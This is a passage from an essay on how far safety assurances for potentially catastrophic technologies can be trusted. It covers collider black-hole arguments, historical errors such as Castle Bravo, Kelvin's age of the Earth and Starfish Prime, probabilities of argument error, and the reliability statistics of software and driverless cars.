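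A white dwarf counts as evidence only if cosmic rays reached it with enough energy, it could stop the black holes, and it is old. A strong magnetic field makes incoming cosmic rays radiate their energy away, so Giddings and Mangano looked for stars with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss. They measured stopping power by the amount of matter along a line through the star. To be stopped, the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would need to cross 0.7 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre with one extra dimension and 6.5 × 10¹⁵ with two. A white dwarf as heavy as the Sun has 13 × 10¹⁵ along its diameter.

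They listed eight stars as examples, with masses between 0.97 and 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to about 2.5 billion years. Their main estimate is that such a star would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, even if all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei. A single trapped black hole would be enough to destroy the star, but all eight stars still exist.

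Neutron stars provide a second check, but their much stronger magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Even in the weakest known fields, about 10⁸ gauss, a proton arriving at right angles to the magnetic axis keeps barely enough energy to match the LHC. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary companion star. A cosmic ray can strike the companion and make a neutral black hole, which then flies into the neutron star unaffected by the field. This check is weaker because it fails if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, unless high-energy neutrinos can make the black holes instead. In 2008 nobody had measured how many such neutrinos there are.

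The repaired argument is much narrower than the count of 10³¹ programmes suggests. As the law professor Eric Johnson pointed out in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Giddings and Mangano's case depended on eight particular white dwarfs, while the CERN report that relied on it referred more loosely to astronomical bodies and drew a stronger conclusion. His criticism of the wording is fair, but a few old white dwarfs are enough if the calculation is right, and the danger arises only if several well-supported pieces of physics are wrong at once. Kent's complaint about the Moon is also weaker here, because thousands of trapped black holes, rather than one, would have had to do no harm.

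### What survivors can learn from surviving

Ellis and colleagues end their count for the Earth by remarking that the planet still exists. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose cosmic rays destroyed 99% of planets before anyone could evolve on them. Everyone on the remaining planets would look back on billions of years of survival, as we do. In the earlier notation for Bayes' theorem, q is the chance of seeing the favourable evidence even if the danger is real. For people asking whether their own planet has survived, q is 1, so the observation leaves the odds unchanged.

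One could argue that our existence is itself evidence that planets are safe, because we were more likely to exist if they are. Philosophers disagree about whether that should count, so it is better to use evidence that does not depend on the answer. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for such evidence. Their simplest suggestion was to look at bodies whose destruction would not have prevented us from existing. The other planets of the solar system have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers see many stars more than ten billion years old. The eight white dwarfs also qualify, because nobody's existence depends on them.

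This method cannot rule out a vacuum bubble, which would expand at practically the speed of light, so we could not see it destroy a distant star before it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when the Earth formed, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if a region waited 100 million years on average for a catastrophe, each extra billion years would make it about 22,000 times less likely to survive. The Earth's relatively late formation would be a strange coincidence in such a universe.

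Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when habitable planets formed to conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Cosmic rays produce high-energy collisions far more often than colliders do, so the risk a collider adds must be much smaller still. The result depends on treating ourselves as typical observers and on the estimated ages of other planets. It also does not cover dangers that have no natural counterpart.

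### Who should do the reviewing?

In a June 2008 blog post, *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, compared the Brookhaven review with LA-602, the report on atmospheric ignition. He thought LA-602 reflected curiosity about the answer, while the Brookhaven review was a work of public relations. He believed physicists could no longer discuss such a risk frankly because merely raising the question threatened their funding. He suggested that an honest assessment would have to be written for scientists alone and kept secret for fifty years.

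The panel's "comfortable margin" supports the complaint. However, the comparison makes LA-602 look better than it should, because its authors wrote after the first test and had no pending decision to defend. Secrecy would also have removed the best check on the Brookhaven review. Kent, who was not on the panel, could find the flaw because the panel had published its figures.

Johnson is concerned about experts' self-interest. A court deciding whether an experiment is safe needs experts, but almost everyone who understands a leading-edge collider works on it or knows people who do. Mangano worked for CERN and co-wrote both the white-dwarf paper and the CERN report based on it, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position there. Johnson writes that the CERN report's five authors all came from CERN's theory division, although the report lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow.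 Ellis later told a magazine that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the public was entitled to see the arguments.

Johnson also describes how the public statements became more certain. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the CERN report found no conceivable danger, and a CERN committee then described the report as proof. CERN's chief scientific officer told a journalist that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, not very small. Johnson advises judges to look beyond the experts' numbers and ask how the assessment came about, who made it and what they stood to lose.

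None of this shows that the white-dwarf calculation is wrong. Anyone can check it against masses and ages that astronomers measured for other reasons. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga publicly disputed the paper, and Giddings and Mangano answered some of his objections but not all. Kent's remedy would have helped in both cases. He proposed agreeing on an acceptable level of risk before the experiment is ready and including experts who have no stake in it.

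At a conference in Oxford in 2008, Mangano estimated that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance of a suitable white dwarf surviving would have been less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson replies, drawing on Ord and colleagues, that the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than that. Even the paper by Kent, a careful critic, overstated the panel's most cautious limit by a factor of two until 2015, when Johnson queried the figure.

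## When has a first-principles assurance failed?

Nuclear explosions have not ignited the atmosphere, and no collider has harmed the planet. To judge first-principles assurances fairly, we also need cases in which people started from well-tested physics and reached a wrong answer. Physicists underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb in 1954, set far too low a limit on the age of the Earth in the nineteenth century, and misjudged the effects of a nuclear explosion in space in 1962. In each case, it matters whether the physical law was wrong or someone misapplied it.

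### Castle Bravo: a reaction nobody counted

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

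The bomb worked by fusing deuterium with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The designers relied on the explosion to make the tritium from lithium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium. Only 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would do nothing. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, so the bomb produced much more tritium, and more neutrons, than they had planned for.

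The designers of the 1954 Bikini bomb applied correct nuclear physics to an incomplete list of reactions, and they made a best estimate rather than a bound. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, by contrast, had counted every nitrogen collision as a reaction. If the bomb's designers had been equally pessimistic and counted all the lithium as fuel, instead of 40 per cent of it, simple scaling would have raised their estimate from 6 megatons to 15. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, because a bomb's yield does not rise in simple proportion to its fuel, but the calculation would have shown them that the yield could be far higher than 6 megatons.

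The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is glad that physicists were wrong about the lithium reaction rather than the nitrogen calculation. Luck was only part of the reason they got the nitrogen calculation right, because it included a margin for what they did not know.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used a physical law to set a limit on the age of the Earth, and he used that limit to overrule geologists who thought the rocks had needed far longer to form. The limit was not a safety assurance, but he derived it from first principles.

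Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid ball that had started out hot throughout and had been cooling from the surface ever since. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness near the surface shows how long the ball has been cooling. If T is the starting temperature, G the rise in temperature per metre of depth, and κ a measure of how fast heat spreads through rock, the age is

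t = T² / (πκG²)

Kelvin took T as 3,900°C and G as 36°C per kilometre. With his value for κ of about 37 square metres a year, the formula gives about 100 million years. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) gives his full range, allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, as 24 to 400 million years. He later settled on about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which is about 11 times the top of his range and 225 times his later figure. The same calculation with modern values still gives only 24 to 96 million years, so better measurements would not have corrected his estimate.

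Kelvin wrongly assumed that the Earth's interior is rigid, though the equation for heat flow and the conservation of energy were both correct. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if the interior could flow, even very slowly, currents would carry heat up from great depths and keep the rock near the surface hot. Perry calculated that a solid layer 50 kilometres thick over a flowing interior would fit the measured temperatures for an Earth of any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

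Kelvin's evidence for a rigid interior came from the tides, which had shown that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the Earth's mantle is as stiff as steel. But tides act over about half a day, and Kelvin needed the rock to stay stiff for many millions of years. Perry reminded him of his own demonstration with cobbler's wax, in which bullets resting on the wax seem not to move but sink to the bottom within a year. Kelvin's calculation was based on an excellent law, but it extrapolated the rock's stiffness far beyond the timescale of the evidence.

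Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's model of the Earth would barely have changed his answer, although people usually blame his error on that omission. Radioactivity, which physicists discovered only later, heats the Earth from within. But American Scientist explains that in 100 million years, heat can escape by conduction only from about the outer 100 kilometres, which hold about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume and so only a small share of its radioactive heat. Kelvin had allowed for an undiscovered source of heat, as Ernest Rutherford reminded him in a lecture in 1904, but his error about the Earth came from a different assumption.

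Kelvin calculated that the energy released as the Sun's material fell together could keep it shining for no more than 100 million years. This limit was wrong because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about. Conservation of energy does hold in the Sun, but the physics of the time was missing a source of energy, and applying that physics more carefully would not have revealed it.

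### Starfish Prime and the borrowed belt

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Critics had warned that it would disturb the Van Allen belts, zones of charged particles trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. Kennedy (1962) answered them in *The President's News Conference* of 9 May with a joke about the belts' discoverer, James Van Allen: "Van Allen says it's not going to affect the belt, and it's his!" He added that scientists were still studying the protests. Time reported that Van Allen and other American scientists had expected any extra radiation to disappear within a few days.

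Just after the test, scientists still doubted that it had had any measurable effect, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Two Weeks Before Bomb Effect Known*. By 20 August, Van Allen was telling reporters that the explosion had "considerably increased" the radiation in the lower part of the belt, according to the same agency's *Van Allen Says Radiation Greater*. Another scientist thought the new radiation might last for months or for five years.

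Van Allen (1963), in *Further Observations on the Starfish and Soviet Artificial Radiation Belts*, gave an average lifetime of about 33 days for energetic electrons in one low part of the new belt. Electrons higher up lasted longer. Hoerlin (1976), in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, a review for Los Alamos, reports that 10 per cent of all the trapped electrons remained after a year. Four months after the test, a heavily shielded instrument in orbit recorded up to 30 rads an hour, compared with 0.15 in almost the same place before the test.

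The radiation damaged the solar cells that powered satellites. The British-American satellite Ariel began to fail four days after the explosion, and two American satellites, Transit 4B and Traac, stopped transmitting within about five weeks. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* also lists Telstar 1, the first satellite to broadcast live television, among the losses.

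The relevant law had not failed. In 1957 the physicist Nicholas Christofilos had predicted that the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from a nuclear explosion in space, and three small tests called Argus confirmed it the following year. Killian (1958) mentioned in a memorandum to President Eisenhower, *Preliminary Results of the ARGUS Experiment*, that the electrons might damage electronics. So physicists had known about the trapping and the danger for almost four years.

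They did not foresee how many electrons would be trapped, or where. Hoerlin thinks the most likely explanation is that jets of radioactive debris shot across the magnetic field lines instead of following them. Some of the debris reached heights of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres or more, and about 5 per cent of the electrons it gave off ended up in the belt. At a height of 400 kilometres, collisions with the thin air clear electrons away in about 50 days, but the electrons in the main part of the belt took from three months to several years to clear.

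The trapped radiation had lasted about a few days after Teak, a megaton-range test in 1958 at a height of 77 kilometres, so the similar forecast for Starfish may have owed as much to earlier tests as to theory. If so, the forecast was partly an extrapolation from a short track record to a test five times as high as Teak and roughly a thousand times as powerful as the Argus bombs. Hans Bethe had been more careful before Teak, writing that at such heights he could hope to indicate only the scale of the effects and not the details.

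### Putting a number on the chance of a mistake

Bravo's designers, Kelvin and the Starfish forecasters all knew a good deal of relevant physics, and none of them could have found the error by checking their sums. Ord and colleagues propose a way to allow for such errors in advance. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

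P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can provide only this probability, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. The second half of the formula covers the case where the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and the illustrative figures are the same as for the Trinity test: a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first half of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second half is one in a million. Together they give a risk slightly over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

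Lowering the report's figure to 10⁻⁴⁰, the figure Mangano gave for black holes, would reduce the total by only 0.1 per cent.

In general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only negligibly lower, while it could be much higher. Allowing for such flaws hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might change an estimate of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

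### How often are careful people wrong?

The formula needs an estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues start with how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical papers, 6.3 in 100,000 had been retracted. The researchers who counted these retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions result from honest mistakes, not misconduct. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted.

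An assurance can also fail because of an arithmetic mistake. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Risk analysts have more time and probably more mathematical skill, so Ord and colleagues suggest that they have about a one in a thousand chance of making a mistake in each simple calculation. The risk grows with the length of the argument. Even if each step has only a one in ten thousand chance of error, an argument with thirty steps has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

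These comparisons are rough. A collider safety report gets far more scrutiny than a typical medical paper, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that physics may be less prone to error. A paper may also be retracted for a flaw that leaves its main conclusion intact. But mistakes slip through easily, even in Ord and colleagues' own paper. They cite Kelvin's age of the Earth as a failed theory and attribute its failure to radioactivity, the explanation that American Scientist rejects.

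In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined past measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light and found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors. Physicists publish each measurement with a standard deviation, which indicates how large an error they expect. If errors follow the usual bell curve and physicists have judged them correctly, a newer result should fall more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations away from the old one only about 2 per cent of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff found that this happened more often.

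In 1941, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, with a stated error of 4. The modern value is 299,792, so the old one was off by four times its stated error. People in general do worse than physicists. When psychologists ask them for ranges that should contain the right answer 98 per cent of the time, 20 to 45 per cent of the ranges typically miss it.

Particle physicists have learned to allow for this. By convention, they do not announce a discovery until the result is five standard deviations from what they would expect without it. Taken literally, that means chance alone would produce such a result about once in 3.5 million times. They need so strict a rule because the stated errors cannot be taken at face value. Results that had seemed very unlikely to be flukes kept turning out to be wrong.

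### When a second argument helps

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk from a flawed argument, provided it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the possibility of error adds one in a billion to the risk, compared with one in a million for a single argument.

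Much of this benefit disappears if the arguments are connected. If the second argument fails in one of every ten cases where the first fails, the chance that both are flawed rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which raises the added risk a hundredfold.

It is also hard to tell from the outside whether two arguments are independent. Kelvin's limit on the Sun's age roughly agreed with his limit on the Earth's age, which must have increased his confidence in both. Both were wrong, for different reasons. Several measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 also agreed closely, and all were about 17 kilometres per second too low. One possible explanation is that experimenters look hard for mistakes when a result is surprising, and stop looking when it matches what others have found.

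### Mangano's objection

Toby Ord presented this argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, two months before CERN was due to switch on the LHC. Mangano was in the audience. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he objected furiously: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that could threaten humanity's survival, not to those with consequences people could repair later. When the magazine's reporter asked whether he could think of another such experiment, Ord reluctantly said no.

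In its headline, the magazine confused the chance that an argument is flawed with the chance of disaster, and it later printed a correction. Ord actually estimated the risk from switching on the LHC at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

Mangano was right that any argument might contain a mistake. But the formula multiplies the probability of a mistake by P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which varies enormously from case to case. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way this could destroy the world, though nobody can prove that it won't, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. The two possibilities cancel out, so the formula gives no reason to hold on to the pencil.

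For the LHC, the most important number is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody had a good way to estimate it. If the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, Ord's range implies that this probability is between one in a thousand and one in ten. The upper end seems much too high, because most mistakes in a report on black holes would not make black holes dangerous, just as most mistakes in LA-602 would not have made the air flammable. The lower end is easier to defend, but it still rests on judgment.

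*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. It discusses a more general form of Mangano's objection, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this objection "Pascal's mugging". The paper replies that the objection hardly matters for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That may be so, but the reply does not help with colliders, where the claimed probabilities are tiny.

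Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might also be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, in which case we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

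## How much safety can a failure-free record prove?

An assurance based on a track record needs a long enough record, but not a complete list of nuclear reactions or a theory of black holes. A machine that has never failed has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher, especially if the machine is new. Statisticians therefore ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record would be surprising.

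### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the smaller this chance, so a clean record is evidence against high values of p. By convention, people often reject any value that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left satisfies

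(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, pn must be about 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three estimates the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on a failure rate as three divided by the number of failure-free trials. The space shuttle had 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster, which gives a limit of 12.5 per cent, or 11.7 per cent by the exact equation. A record of that length therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of roughly one in eight.

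This means that if the true rate were above 12 per cent, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 12 per cent, because that probability also depends on what we believed about the rate before the first flight.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. Under his rule of succession, the chance of failure on the next trial after n successes is 1/(n + 2). After 24 flights that is 1 in 26 (about 4 per cent). This is lower than the rule of three's 12 per cent because it averages over all possible rates, while the rule of three gives the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well. Laplace's starting assumption also implies an even chance that the first flight fails, and few engineers would launch a machine they thought that likely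 to fail.

The rule of three also gives a well-known estimate for driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) notes that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour.

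The distance needed is much longer if people do die, or if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) quotes RAND's figure of about 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement, a distance over which some 43 deaths would be expected.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

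A common safety target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

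They asked how long a program is likely to keep running if it has already run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that its failure rate is constant, and they started with no preference among the possible rates. The chance that it runs for a further t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 91 per cent chance of running for another 100 hours without failure, a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. So with no other evidence, a system has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. A 50 per cent chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Under the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence in the failure rate would require three times as long.

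Starting with a more favourable opinion of the program helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who watches a program run for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million more. In their example, this observer must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

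Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the software would wait, on average, more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

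Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to test whether developers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen below one in a thousand after programmers removed six bugs. A line fitted to those results implied that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years on average, and the prediction relies on the line continuing to fit over another eleven powers of ten.

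Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so programmers need another long failure-free run to be confident they have not made the system worse.

The limit depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers running ten inputs a second could reach the same target in 16 months if the system receives only one input a day in use. This could help with systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown system. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000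 demands. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulator was realistic and could recognise a wrong answer.

Littlewood and Strigini thought their main conclusion still held, and the targets had become stricter. The protection system of a reactor proposed for Britain was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a target a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's twenty years earlier.

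Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. For aircraft software, they accept evidence that the developers followed good practice, although nobody can show that good practice produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs to be safer than that must also have separate protection systems.

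### What other evidence can add

If a clean record cannot support a strong claim alone, some of the confidence has to come from other evidence. For a driverless car, this might include simulations, the history of similar projects or checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. Bayes' theorem can combine this evidence with the miles driven, but the standard method requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify probabilities in such detail, and the answer depends heavily on them when there are few or no failures.

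Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers." The calculation then uses whichever detailed opinion consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring answer.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question. The least reassuring opinion assigns the remaining 10 per cent to a death rate barely worse than that of human drivers, because deaths would soon reveal a much worse rate. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must rise to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1, to reach 95 per cent confidence. After n miles without a death, the odds are multiplied by e raised to the power n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the death rates in the unsafe and safe cases. This factor reaches 2.1 after 69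 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, well over RAND's figure.

The saving in the first case is smaller than it looks, because the assessor was already 90 per cent confident that the car was safe enough, and 69 million miles raised this to 95 per cent. Most of the assurance came from the initial judgment, which somebody has to justify. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that safety assessments made before operation can be badly wrong. This is another example of argument error, which affects assurances based on records whenever they rely on anything besides the record.

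### What has to stay the same

The calculations so far assume that every trial, past or future, carries the same risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program that cannot handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen it run perfectly for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020. The rule of three would put its chance of failing the next day at no more than about 0.2 per cent, although it was certain to fail.

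A thousand copies running side by side would have logged 35 million hours without failure and then all failed on the same day. None of those hours fell on a leap day, so none of them tested for this fault.

Daniels and Tudor conclude that many statistical models of software reliability do not deserve confidence. Littlewood and Strigini answer this kind of criticism by arguing that we are uncertain how software will behave, and that probability is the natural way to express uncertainty. They seem right about that, but a probability based on a failure-free record still holds only under conditions like those in which the record was collected.

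Taken strictly, this means the count returns to zero whenever anyone changes the software, the hardware or the way people use the system. Driverless-car companies update their software and enter new cities all the time, so they would never build up a record. Zhao and colleagues looked for a compromise. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, just enough for the claim above, and the company wants to make the same claim in another.

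| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed there without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The same figures apply to a new version of the software. Even a 1 per cent doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With a 20 per cent doubt, the car needs more miles in the second city than it needed in the first. This seems absurd, but it happens because the assessor had direct evidence, before any driving, that the car would be very safe in the first city, and has only the comparison for the second. Miles driven in the first city cannot remove the possibility that the second is worse. Beyond a certain point, extra miles in the first city even reduce confidence in the car's safety in the second, because they suggest that the first city may be unusually easy.

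*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 traffic situations handled without failure in winter provide as much evidence of safety in summer as about 120 handled without failure in summer.

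The record must also distinguish between kinds of failure. If the monitor that decides when a driverless car should brake misses a hazard, someone may die, whereas needless braking is a nuisance. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if a log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

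### Building confidence in stages

Assessors may be able to show that a system will probably be safe for the next year even if they cannot show that it will be safe for its whole life. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability that the software contains no dangerous faults. This is useful because software without such faults will not cause a dangerous failure however long it runs.

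Suppose engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the software in a fleet of cars is sound, and the fleet then runs for a year without a dangerous software failure. If faulty software would have failed almost immediately, the clean year shows that the software is sound. If faulty software would hardly ever fail, the next year will probably be clean anyway. The chance of a second clean year is lowest between these extremes, when faulty software would have a 41 per cent chance of a clean year. The first clean year then raises the chance that the software is sound from 50 to 71 per cent, and the chance of a second clean year is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.41, or 83 per cent. With no evidence except the first year, that chance would have been 50 per cent.

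The worst-case chance of no failures falls as the forecast covers a longer period. It is about 60 per cent for the next ten years, and over longer periods it falls back towards the original 50 per cent. A larger fleet also lowers the chance, because it does more driving each year. If the company doubles its fleet after the first year, the worst-case chance of a failure-free second year falls from 83 to 75 per cent.

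*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to how fast a company should expand its fleet of cars. It defines a "confidence horizon" as how much longer the system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Each stage without an accident extends the horizon and can justify a larger next stage. But a growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner, so a regulator who wants to keep the risk within the limit has to control how many cars the company adds.

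This is a sensible way to expand, but the first stage still needs other evidence of safety because there is no record to rely on, and other road users bear the risk whether or not they agreed to it. A major software update between stages also makes the earlier record weaker evidence, because it came from a different system. The method therefore suits a few automated trucks in a mine better than millions of constantly updated cars on public roads.

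### What the driverless miles support

Waymo publishes how far its cars have travelled with no human driver. By September 2025 the total was 127 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026, Waymo put it at 271.3 million, more than half of it driven in the previous nine months.

The total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated in 2016, but it does not provide the proof RAND described. RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies and that neither the cars nor their surroundings change. Waymo's main comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, so it does not give a death rate. At the 2013 human death rate, we would expect only about three deaths over this distance, too few to measure a modest difference between Waymo and human drivers.

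Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage provides stronger evidence about them. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers on similar streets would have had about 58. Luck might have played a part in so small a count, but the difference is far too large to be luck alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about 0.03 such crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. The difference is also far too large to be luck for crashes with any injury, where the figures are about 180 for Waymo and 1,020 for human drivers.

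They could still reflect an unfair comparison. Companies must report almost every crash of a driverless car, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this in its count of all injuries but not in its count of serious ones, where a correction would probably make its cars look even better. It also adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

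An independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which required some judgment, and found 64 involving Waymo's cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent for Waymo, close to the 82 per cent that the company reports for its longer record.

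The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The miles therefore strongly support the claim that, during this period, Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than average human drivers would have on similar streets in the same cities. They provide little evidence about freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its human benchmark, or about cities with very different weather. They provide no evidence about other companies' cars, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those because the companies do not publish their mileage.

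The miles also cannot show that the cars are a hundred times less likely than human drivers to be involved in a death. By the rule of three, that would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. At Waymo's average pace over the nine months to June 2026, its cars would need more than 140 years to drive that far.

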